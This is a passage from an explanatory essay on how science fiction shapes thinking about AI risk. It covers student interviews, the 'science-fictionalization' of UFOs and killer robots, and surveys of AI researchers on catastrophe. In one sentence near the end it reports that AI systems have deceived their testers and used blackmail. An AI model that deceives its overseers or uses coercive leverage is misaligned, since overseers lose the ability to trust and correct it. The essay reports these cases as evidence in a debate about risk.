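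The gap could matter for politics even if nobody is frightened. People who can describe only what they want to prevent may find it hard to say what AI should be for, and may leave that decision to the companies that build it. One student wanted more hopeful fiction so that people would have a future to aim for instead of adapting to whatever technology came next. Vicsek and Pinter recommend an exercise called backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works out the steps that would lead there. They accept that the exercise would do little for public debate if its results never reached anyone outside the group.

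It is less certain that science fiction causes the gap. People may find disaster easier to describe than happiness on any subject. Most of us could describe a terrible holiday in more detail than a perfect one. The students clearly used films to build their bad futures, but they might have imagined those futures without them. To find out, researchers could give some people a detailed story about a good future with AI and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups to describe a good future of their own. They could also ask the same people to imagine good and bad futures for medicine or cities, to see whether the imbalance is greater for AI.

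The interviews can't show how common the gap is, because 60 students at universities in the capital don't represent Hungary, let alone other countries. But the films they mentioned were mostly American, and Vicsek and Pinter heard no references to Hungarian science fiction. Students in other countries where Hollywood dominates may well give similar answers.

### After ChatGPT

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 of the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Many in the earlier group had never used anything they considered real AI, so films were often their main source of ideas about it. Some had tried Apple's voice assistant Siri but didn't think it counted.

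By the later interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films to describe what they expected and talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Students in the earlier group often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever. By 2024 that belief had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already taking over creative work. Some fears therefore grew without the influence of films, as people learned more about the technology.

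The two groups were different people and had also lived through two years of news about AI, so personal experience may not explain the whole change. But that explanation fits an earlier study that Pintér describes, in which Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues introduced people to a real robot designed for city streets. Participants arrived with hopes and fears from films and adjusted both to what the robot could do.

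Students drew different conclusions from using ChatGPT. Some thought it showed how exaggerated the films were, while others reasoned that if a machine could already hold a fluent conversation, the films might not be so far-fetched. Many students in the later group still found it hard to describe a good future. A student who uses a chatbot for essays learns what today's AI does well and badly, but learns little about whether a far more capable system would be safe.

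## Does resemblance to science fiction make a warning easier to dismiss?

Fear of sounding like science fiction has kept people from giving warnings. For several years, disarmament groups declined to campaign against autonomous weapons, partly because they expected audiences to think of Hollywood and stop listening. Less is known about how audiences react, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether comparing a warning to science fiction makes people trust it less.

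### How a subject becomes fiction

Science-fictionalization means treating a real issue as something that belongs to science fiction, so that people who raise it look foolish. The idea comes from the article *Sovereignty and the UFO*, in which Wendt and Duvall (2008) asked why governments and scientists had made so little effort to find out what unidentified flying objects are.

The political scientists Wendt and Duvall argued that nobody had looked carefully enough at UFOs to rule out alien spacecraft, though they did not claim that any UFO was one. Of the more than 100,000 UFOs reported since 1947, they estimated that 25 to 30 percent remained unexplained. They also pointed out that the American government had paid for a search for signals from intelligent life around distant stars, although there was no evidence that such life existed. They concluded that there was a taboo on taking UFOs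 seriously, which they summed up as a rule against trying very hard to find out what UFOs are.

Their article uses the phrase "science fictionalization" only once, to describe how the media treat UFOs. Combined with the rest of their account, the phrase describes a loop.

1. The media treat the subject as material for films. People who hear about it recognise the plot and assume they already know what to think.
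2. Raising the subject therefore costs standing. Wendt and Duvall warn that researchers who take UFOs seriously will struggle to get funding and publish, and that their reputations will suffer.
3. People with reputations to protect keep away from it, including some who privately think it deserves study.
4. A newcomer sees that no respected scientist works on the subject and concludes that there is nothing in it, which makes it look even more like fiction.

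The loop can operate without a conspiracy and without anyone in it having examined the evidence. For the third step, Wendt and Duvall borrow Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of public opinion, the "spiral of silence". People who think they are in a minority tend to keep quiet, so their view looks rarer than it is, and others who share it keep quiet too. In a 1970s survey of American astronomers that Wendt and Duvall cite, just over half of those who replied said that UFOs certainly or probably deserved scientific study. However, only about half of the astronomers replied, and those interested in UFOs may have been more likely to reply.

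A loop like this can explain why people avoid a subject, but it can't show that they are wrong to avoid it. Scientists also avoid subjects that are worthless, and someone with a bad idea can always blame a taboo for its poor reception. Wendt and Duvall respond by separating the question of whether UFOs are alien from the question of whether there is enough evidence to justify a proper study. Answering yes to the first requires strong evidence, but the second requires much less because the discovery would be so important. They accuse sceptics of refusing to consider the second question until the first is answered. But this reasoning could justify studying almost anything if the stakes were high enough.

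Researchers may also avoid a futuristic subject because it is hard to study well. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) describe experiments that simulate future technology to see how people would react to it. They suggest that scientists have been slow to adopt the method because of serious doubts about its validity. For example, people's behaviour in a simulation may be a poor guide to what they would do once the technology was real. An outsider who sees scientists avoiding the subject can't tell whether they fear ridicule or just doubt the method.

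Wendt and Duvall's article offers a small test of the taboo. Within months of publication it had acquired "notoriety", according to a 2008 post on Good Authority. *The “UFO Taboo” Is What IR Theorists Make of It* (Murphy, 2023) examined how other scholars had cited it since. They cited it about as often as comparable articles, or somewhat more, which a strong taboo should have prevented. But few discussed UFOs. Passing mentions outnumbered real discussions by nearly two to one, and by 17 to 5 in the most prestigious group of journals. Murphy concludes that scholars may mention the taboo freely but still avoid the subject it covers. The evidence is suggestive at best, because he didn't count passing mentions of other articles, and academics cite many works without discussing them.

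The American government has done much to weaken the taboo on UFOs since 2008. Murphy notes that a Pentagon report in 2021 listed "sociocultural stigmas" among the obstacles to collecting data on UFOs, and that the government later set up an office to receive reports. Wendt and Duvall had argued that private doubts would change nothing and that people with authority would have to break the taboo in public.

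### The campaign against "killer robots"

The best-documented case of science-fictionalization in the debate about AI is the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. For a study published in 2016, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed the campaign's main events. She had written about part of this case earlier in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014).

Scientists began to warn about these weapons in 2007. Two years later, some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups refused. Between 2007 and 2010, they saw the subject as too futuristic. They worried that people would dismiss it as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up fears that came from films. People in policy work call this problem the "giggle factor", meaning that an audience laughs at a subject before hearing the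 argument.

The groups stayed away because they expected ridicule, though most had not yet experienced any. They had some reason to expect it, because journalists had been using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to illustrate stories about military robots since at least 2007. A lack of time may also have contributed to their refusal, since many disarmament groups spent those years working on cluster bombs, which a treaty banned in 2008.

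According to Carpenter, the groups changed their minds because of deaths from drone strikes and the progress of real weapons programmes. People piloted the drones remotely, but the drones made autonomous weapons easier to imagine. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report on where military robotics was heading. Its examples included South Korean sentry robots that could detect intruders and an experimental American aircraft that could fly without a pilot. The *Terminator* films were as famous in 2012 as they had been in 2007, but campaigners could now cite real machines.

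Campaigners against autonomous weapons still prepared for ridicule. Article 36, the first disarmament group to call for a ban, admitted in its opening statement that some people might dismiss the subject as science fiction, then listed ways in which existing weapons already relied less on human decisions. The international coalition that launched in April 2013 called itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

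Campaigners chose that name even though they were afraid of sounding like a film. They reasoned that journalists would make the comparison whatever they called themselves, so they might as well get some attention from it. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, compared this to advice from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He thought it best to mention science fiction at the start and then move on to the real world, because an audience already thinking about the Terminator would be distracted until somebody brought it up.

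Apart from its name, the campaign kept fiction out of its arguments. Its reports to governments used the term "fully autonomous weapons" and drew on the laws of war. One of these laws, distinction, requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians. Another, proportionality, forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who helped found the scientists' committee, said in 2008 that he could see no way for a robot to tell combatants from civilians. A military lawyer could debate that claim without having an opinion on whether machines would ever rebel.

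The campaign also tried not to look like a film. Its logo showed gears and a crosshair, and its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said that it had told journalists in its first press release that the subject was not the Terminator. Campaigners called this "de-science-fictionalizing" the issue.

Carpenter found that the campaigners also chose not to base their case on the danger that machine intelligence might escape human control, the claim that sounded most like a film. They focused on weapons that worked as designed and killed the wrong people, or that left nobody to answer for the deaths.

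In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Carpenter, who was there, heard no campaigner against the weapons mention *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* during the debate. The speakers who brought up science fiction, including Frankenstein, opposed the campaign. Nils Melzer, a legal expert at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and said that he would be objective and would not demonize the weapons. Carpenter took this as a criticism of the campaign. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thought such weapons might behave better than soldiers, accused the campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype".

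A speaker can use a slide like Melzer's to discredit opponents without answering their arguments. The audience sees the picture, remembers the film and may assume that the campaigners got their fears from it. The campaigners would then have had to spend time rejecting a comparison they had avoided making.

The press did much the same without meaning harm. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the Geneva meeting under a headline about "Judgment Day", with a still from *RoboCop*. Writers connected with the campaign told Carpenter they were surprised and dismayed when editors added Hollywood images to their articles.

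Fiction also helped the campaign. Ordinary people understood the phrase "killer robots" at once, and editors wanted to print it. When a new version of *RoboCop* came out in February 2014, Wareham used it to discuss real policy in a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". That May, just before the Geneva meeting, she published another called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Once the campaign had technical reports and sympathetic governments behind it, a film could attract an audience with less risk that people would mistake the film for the whole argument.

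A formal United Nations meeting took place only a year after the launch, so the resemblance to science fiction didn't stop governments from discussing the subject. Ten years later the talks had produced no treaty, but the resemblance probably had little to do with that, because countries developing such weapons have military reasons to oppose a ban.

Much of this account depends on what campaigners told Carpenter. Campaigners like to describe themselves as sober and their critics as unfair, and they may remember past decisions as more strategic than they were. The refusals before 2010 are more convincing evidence, because it reflects badly on an organisation to admit that it ignored a danger for fear of looking silly. Carpenter could also check some claims herself, such as who mentioned the Terminator in Geneva.

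### Generals who mention the Terminator

American defence officials have compared real weapons to the Terminator with no obvious damage to their careers. Reynolds (2023) collected several examples in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, described a "Terminator conundrum". He wondered what would happen when AI guided a machine that could kill, and how anyone would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if those decisions were worse.

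They could probably say this partly because of their rank. Few people would think a four-star general had got all his ideas about weapons from films. What they wanted from their audience probably mattered too. Work described Terminators belonging to a foreign power, which supported the case for keeping American technology ahead of China's and Russia's. The campaigners wanted governments to give up a weapon, which gave officials who disliked that request a motive to ridicule the comparison that they didn't have when Work made it.

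Wendt and Duvall describe a similar exception. Scientists scorned research on extra-sensory perception, yet the American and Soviet governments paid for it during the Cold War because mind reading would have been useful for spying.

Missile defence shows that a proposal can survive ridicule even when the mocking name catches on. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet missiles, parts of which might be based in space. The next day Senator Edward Kennedy called the idea a "Star Wars" scheme. The name became so common that many people never learned the official one, the Strategic Defense Initiative, but the programme still received billions of dollars. The most damaging criticism was technical. Reynolds notes that David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of its advisory panels, resigned in 1985 because he thought the software could not be trusted.

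Other officials use "science fiction" to mean technology that people have not yet seen work. John Shanahan, an Air Force general who led military AI projects, told Congress that until people get to play with AI, "it's science fiction". He complained that nobody believed in the technology because they hadn't watched it in use. If he was right, demonstrations are the best way to counter science-fictionalization, and rewording a warning will help less.

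Reynolds thinks the officials' comparisons carry a danger other than ridicule. They may encourage an arms race, since no side wants to be without Terminators if its rivals have them, and they make it harder to notice how armies actually use AI, such as to sort intelligence and help choose targets. But he collected what officials said and did not measure how their listeners reacted, so some of Selva's audience may have found the comparison ridiculous.

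### What experiments have tested

The closest thing to a direct experiment concerns a blog post about zombies. In May 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published "Preparedness 101: Zombie Apocalypse", which recommended the same supplies and plans for a zombie attack that readers would need in a flood or hurricane. According to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015), the blog went from about 80 views an hour to about 30,000, and had more than two million within a week.

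In *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign*, Fraustino and Ma tested whether readers would act on the advice. Newswise reports that 232 college students took part. Some read the zombie post, and others read the same text with natural disasters in place of the zombies. The researchers also varied whether the message looked like social media or a traditional format, which made no difference. Students who read about zombies were less likely than the others to say that they would get an emergency kit, make a plan or look for more information.

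This fits the worry about ridicule, since the CDC's zombie message attracted attention but weakened people's intentions to prepare. But the CDC was joking, and its readers knew it. The students may have responded to the humour rather than the fiction, and a researcher who warns about extinction isn't trying to be funny. Zombies are also impossible, whereas people disagree about whether a dangerous superintelligence is. Finally, Fraustino and Ma asked students what they intended to do, and a person can believe a warning completely without intending to act on it.

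Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons found that the words "killer robots" barely changed people's opinions, a result that bears on ridicule as well as fear. When she published an early version on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a reader objected that the label might belittle a serious subject. Carpenter replied that her test could have picked up an effect in either direction and had found neither. This should reassure campaigners somewhat, but she didn't ask respondents whether the campaign seemed credible, and people can oppose a weapon while thinking that those campaigning against it are cranks.

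Two experiments on AI in general also did not test how far people trusted someone who was warning them. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI after people had seen menacing or friendly machines from films (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). For a student thesis, Obozintsev tested articles that presented AI as a Frankenstein's monster, or science running out of control. On its own, this frame had no discernible effect on what students felt or thought about AI.

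Research on fiction suggests that the label "science fiction" may matter less than people fear. In *The literary genre effect*, people read either a realistic story or a science fiction version that differed by one word. They judged the two versions equally good and understood them equally well. This result may not extend to news about AI risk, because a picture of a metal skull above an article is a much stronger cue than one word, and fiction readers have no reason to ask whether the author is credible.

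There is no direct test, so the strongest evidence that a comparison to science fiction hurts a warning is the behaviour of people who have tried to give one. Disarmament groups stayed silent because of the comparison, and their opponents put it on slides because they expected it to weaken the warning, though both sides could have been wrong about how the audience would react.

### What carries over to extinction

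Warnings that AI could end humanity are strongly affected by the first step of the loop because their plot is one of the best known in cinema. In other ways, they start from a better position than claims about UFOs did, since nobody doubts that AI exists or that companies are trying to make it more capable. The dispute is over what AI might do, and people can study that without first proving that their subject exists.

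The campaign against autonomous weapons is a less encouraging precedent. Campaigners escaped the giggle factor partly by showing people drone deaths and prototype weapons, but nobody can show people an extinction. They could also draw on the laws of war, which gave them a respectable vocabulary and a standard that governments had already accepted. And they could make a complete argument for a ban without the idea of machines escaping control, whereas people who warn that an AI system might escape control and kill everyone can't leave that idea out.

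A warning can be taken seriously without a full demonstration of the danger, as happened with asteroids. Astronomers who worried about asteroid impacts also risked being laughed at, but they could point to craters and to the object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, flattening some 2,000 square kilometres of forest. By 2008, Wendt and Duvall could cite asteroid impacts as a danger that the authorities had recently come to recognise.

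AI researchers also have partial demonstrations, such as the deception and blackmail by AI systems that Amodei cites, but these are less conclusive than a crater. An astronomer can calculate what a larger asteroid would do because the same physics applies at any size. Nobody can extrapolate as reliably from a system that deceives its testers to one that could overpower humanity. A sceptic can therefore accept the result of each experiment and still dismiss the conclusion as science fiction.

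A warning's resemblance to fiction doesn't show that it is false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. Some scholars nevertheless treat the resemblance as a refutation. *Orga is not Mecha* traces the claim that superintelligent machines threaten humanity to fiction, and calls the fear irrational because fiction is not science. Thelot's argument from the likeness to the Book of Revelation has the same flaw.

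A better argument for doubting warnings that resemble fiction starts from Bostrom's "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate dangers that make a good plot. When a forecast closely matches a film, the forecaster may have taken it from the film without noticing, and listeners should ask what other grounds there are for it. It is fair to ask this of anyone who predicts a war against robot soldiers. Bostrom's paperclip argument does have other grounds, because it gives reasons at each step and does not rely on the audience having seen a film.

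It may be impossible to keep fiction out of the discussion. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that people judge an unfamiliar danger by whatever examples come to mind, and that history has few examples of the end of the world, especially from a new technology. Experts and the public both use stories instead. Even if a speaker never mentions the Terminator, the audience may be thinking about it, as Garlasco assumed.

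Invented stories can also make a distant danger feel real if they are about the listener's own life. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which people worked with an AI system to imagine how a remote policy problem could affect them personally. For attacks on satellites, this changed their policy views by 0.54 standard deviations more than a ready-made story did, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 70th. For cuts in science funding, the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations.

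One possible reason is that people had firmer opinions about science funding. The topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and people's politics explained more of their views on it. Extinction from AI has also been in the news, so opinions on it may be similarly hard to change.

Some participants rejected the stories they were given. One thought a 14-month wait to see a specialist was unrealistic for a disease like cancer. Others found the wait believable but didn't accept that cuts in science funding would cause it. Anyone who describes how AI might end the world has to invent many more details, and a listener who finds one silly may reject the whole warning.

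## Was it taboo among AI researchers to talk about catastrophe?

Some AI researchers hid their worries about catastrophe from colleagues, but the subject was not completely taboo. Famous scientists raised it in public from the 1950s on, and the field's main professional society spent months on it in 2008 and 2009. Most researchers who said nothing before 2023 probably thought the danger was unlikely or too distant to work on.

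Outsiders can't tell what members of a profession think from their silence. An AI researcher could have kept quiet for any of the reasons in this table, and a different change would end each kind of silence.

| Reason for silence | What the researcher thinks | What would end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | I'm worried, but my colleagues would laugh | Respected colleagues speak first |
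| Fear for career or funding | I'm worried, but saying so could cost me a job or a grant | Jobs and grants for work on the danger |
| Honest disbelief | This isn't going to happen | Evidence that it could |
| The topic is premature | It might happen, but nobody can do useful work on it yet | Faster progress in AI, or a problem that people can start on now |

Silence about catastrophe is a sign of a taboo only if researchers feared ridicule or feared for their careers or funding. The reasons for silence can also overlap, since people whose careers depend on building AI have a motive to believe that it is safe.

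### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 radio talk, Turing described the danger of machines surpassing us as "remote but not astronomically remote". In another talk that year, he predicted great opposition to building such machines from religious objectors and from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He did not suggest that people would laugh at anyone who warned about the machines.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) complained that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques". He thought they did so because they believed that a machine can only do what its maker puts into it, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program that learned to beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

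Wiener also argued that a fast machine could do damage before anyone understood what it was doing. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win a real war on points but leave the nation destroyed. People therefore had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was what they really wanted. Researchers still worry about this problem. The dismissal Wiener described was honest disbelief, and he was able to answer it in *Science*, a leading journal.

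I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued in a 1965 paper that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He added that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes his next remark, that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

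Good did not say that scientists were afraid to make the point. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he attributed most scientists' early attitude toward thinking machines to "biological induction". He presumably meant that they expected only living things to think, because everything known to think had been alive.

Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", according to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only Good's assistant knew it existed. Good was in his eighties and had no career left to protect, so it would be a mistake to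 assume fear kept him quiet.

### The society's panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to study the field's long-term future. The group's terms of reference, which AAAI published, included the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about it. The *New York Times* article that mentioned HAL was about this group's meeting at Asilomar.

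The two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), summarised the discussions in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Its members suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The members connected fear of intelligent machines with popular novels and films, and hopes of utopia with futurists such as Kurzweil. A young researcher who read this would have learned that senior people saw loss of control as a layperson's worry.

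The panel's members still agreed that more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could judge how likely one was. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many members disagreed with the general scepticism.

Bart Selman later recalled in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist. One outside group was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky had helped to found. It described its interest as "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling" and dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion as science fiction.

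Selman wrote that about five years after the panel met, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to machines starting to see and hear, after more than fifty years of effort. In 2009 the chairs had reported that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing, so they had reason to doubt that AI would soon get out of hand. If Selman is right, the early silence came more from disbelief and a sense that the topic was premature than from fear.

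### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known argument that the topic was premature. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet landed. In a longer version quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he accepted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said this was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

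*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng did not object to other people forming a committee on killer robots but said, "I don't want to be on it". The participant list for AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* shows that he had already been on one, as one of the panel's 25 members.

Ng's joking comparison contains a reasonable argument, that people should work on problems they can make progress on. But a student who hears a famous researcher make the joke also learns that people who worry about superintelligence look foolish. A researcher who honestly thinks a topic is premature can therefore give others a reason to fear ridicule without meaning to.

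Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Both comparisons depend on how soon advanced AI will arrive. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the forecast date was 2047, far sooner than the hundreds of years Ng had suggested.

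### The Puerto Rico meeting and the "battle"

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. Conn wrote in *The AI Wars* (2015) that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of that year, "but that all changed quickly". At the end of the year, Conn welcomed a *Washington Post* article that said the movement had gone mainstream. Conn was writing for the institute, which had good reason to describe its own conference as a turning point. Selman dates the change slightly earlier and attributes it to a technical cause.

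The conference helped change the incentives. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that month, and by July it had chosen 37 research projects to fund. Researchers who had kept quiet about the danger for fear of losing grants could now apply for funding to study it.

The subject took longer to become respectable. Eden's 2016 report, quoted earlier on the mockery of Musk and Hawking, refers in its subtitle to a "Battle on the Legitimacy of the Debate". Eden argued that critics were attacking people's right to raise the subject, which created a largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether it mattered at all. At conference sessions he organised in 2009 and 2010, no participant argued that people should ignore the risks, but people who thought the subject worthless would seldom attend such sessions. Critics did accept his invitation to write replies for a book published in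 2013, so they were not refusing all discussion.

Journalists may have made the division look sharper than it was. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained that stories about AI risk kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Ng and Yann LeCun, and left out the researchers who were concerned. In a passage reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, he wrote that sceptics and believers both thought a few bright people should start on the problem but nobody should panic or ban research. If so, the two sides already agreed on what to do next, and much of the argument was about how seriously to speak of the danger.

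### How a group can hide its own opinion

The spiral of silence, which Wendt and Duvall used to explain the neglect of UFOs, could also have hidden researchers' worries about AI. It can produce what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, where many people privately hold a view but each believes that few others do. Suppose 40 out of 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe and three of them say so. Each of the other 37 hears only those three, concludes that almost everyone disagrees, and keeps quiet.

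The best illustration comes from the Future of Life Institute's second conference, held at Asilomar in 2017. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes a popular talk there on "breaking the taboo". The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI safety in secret so that his professor would not find out, and who later learned that the professor was hiding the same work from everyone else. The story is perhaps suspiciously neat, and outsiders cannot check it with the two men because the conference discouraged people from reporting who had said what.

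Telling each worried researcher privately that others are worried would help only a little, because none of them would know who else had been told. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A public event can create common knowledge, but it can also make people appear to agree when they don't. Alexander joked that the Asilomar conference had done its job whether or not the agreement existed.

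Anonymous surveys avoid this problem because people can answer without their colleagues finding out. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 experts about the long-run effects of machines that could do most human jobs. On average, they gave an 18 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. But some of them had been attending conferences on the future of AI, and the average among highly cited researchers was lower, at 8 percent.

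Katja Grace and colleagues later ran three larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | People who replied | Typical chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Wanted more priority for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | about half |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |

The typical estimate is the median, so half of the respondents gave a higher figure. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

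The typical estimate was the same in 2016, when few researchers spoke publicly about extinction, as in 2023, after hundreds had signed a statement about it. This suggests that researchers did not become more open because private concern had suddenly risen across the field. Grace (2017) had already written in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that worry about AI was "no longer a fringe view".

Many respondents to the 2016 survey also considered the topic premature. The survey described Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous. About 70 percent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60 percent thought that working on it was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI. That view is enough to explain why they were working on something else, even without a taboo.

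These surveys had response rates of only 15 to 21 percent, and people who care about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. A researcher who answers 5 percent may also be expressing uncertainty rather than serious worry.

Pluralistic ignorance requires people to misjudge what their colleagues think, so a survey of private opinion alone cannot establish it. To test for such misjudgments, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language technology researchers in 2022 for their own views and their guesses about everyone else's. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The main misjudgments Michael and colleagues reported were about other subjects, such as what larger models could achieve. By then, at least in that branch of AI, worried researchers do not seem to have greatly underestimated how many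 others were worried.

People can also read the same poll in opposite ways. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another member of the AAAI panel, asked fellows of the society when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. Etzioni announced that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, though he had not asked them whether it would be dangerous. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the headline could equally have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

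### The 2023 statement and Hinton's departure

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

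In a preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They hoped to overcome this and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concerns. A one-sentence statement suited that aim because people could sign it even if they disagreed about what the danger was or what to do about it. The names were also published together, so nobody had to be the first to sign publicly.

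Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who expect AI to cause catastrophe, when many more expressed concerns in private. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* calls the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Hendrycks was describing pluralistic ignorance, but he offered no figures and was promoting a statement he had organised. At least one signatory, Altman, had already voiced his concerns publicly, writing on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

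Hinton had announced earlier that month that he was leaving Google. Newser later reported that he left because he felt the company had abandoned caution in competing with ChatGPT. But Hinton had written on Twitter that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. His reason is closer to the discretion that many employees feel they owe to an employer than to fear of ridicule or of losing a job, and such discretion could silence people in any industry.

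Hinton's views had also changed. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." So for most of his career, he had been quiet about extinction mainly because he thought the danger was distant. He was also 75 and had won the highest award in computing, so speaking out was less risky for him than for a doctoral student. Bengio, who changed his mind at about the same time, wrote that it was emotionally hard to accept that his life's work might do great harm. People who avoid a thought because it is painful aren't judging the evidence freely, even though they aren't hiding their opinion from anyone.

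### The opposite complaint

Some researchers who study AI's present harms say that people in the field are instead under pressure to talk about catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who led an AI ethics team at Google, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that wealthy donors were steering the field towards speculative dangers. Many of those donors supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with money and time. On this account, students who want grants learn to focus on superintelligence rather than biased software.

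The growth in grants since 2015 makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how many people changed their research or kept quiet as a result. Nobody seems to have surveyed ethics researchers or sceptics about it anonymously. Ng, who was famous enough to speak freely, made a related complaint at Stanford in 2017. He said that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

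Of the people in this dispute, Gebru suffered the best-documented harm to her career. She left Google in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The paper was about matters such as bias and energy use, and the pressure came from an employer that sold the technology, so the case does not support the complaint about donors. It does show that researchers could lose their jobs for criticising AI even if they didn't mention extinction.

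### Was fiction to blame?

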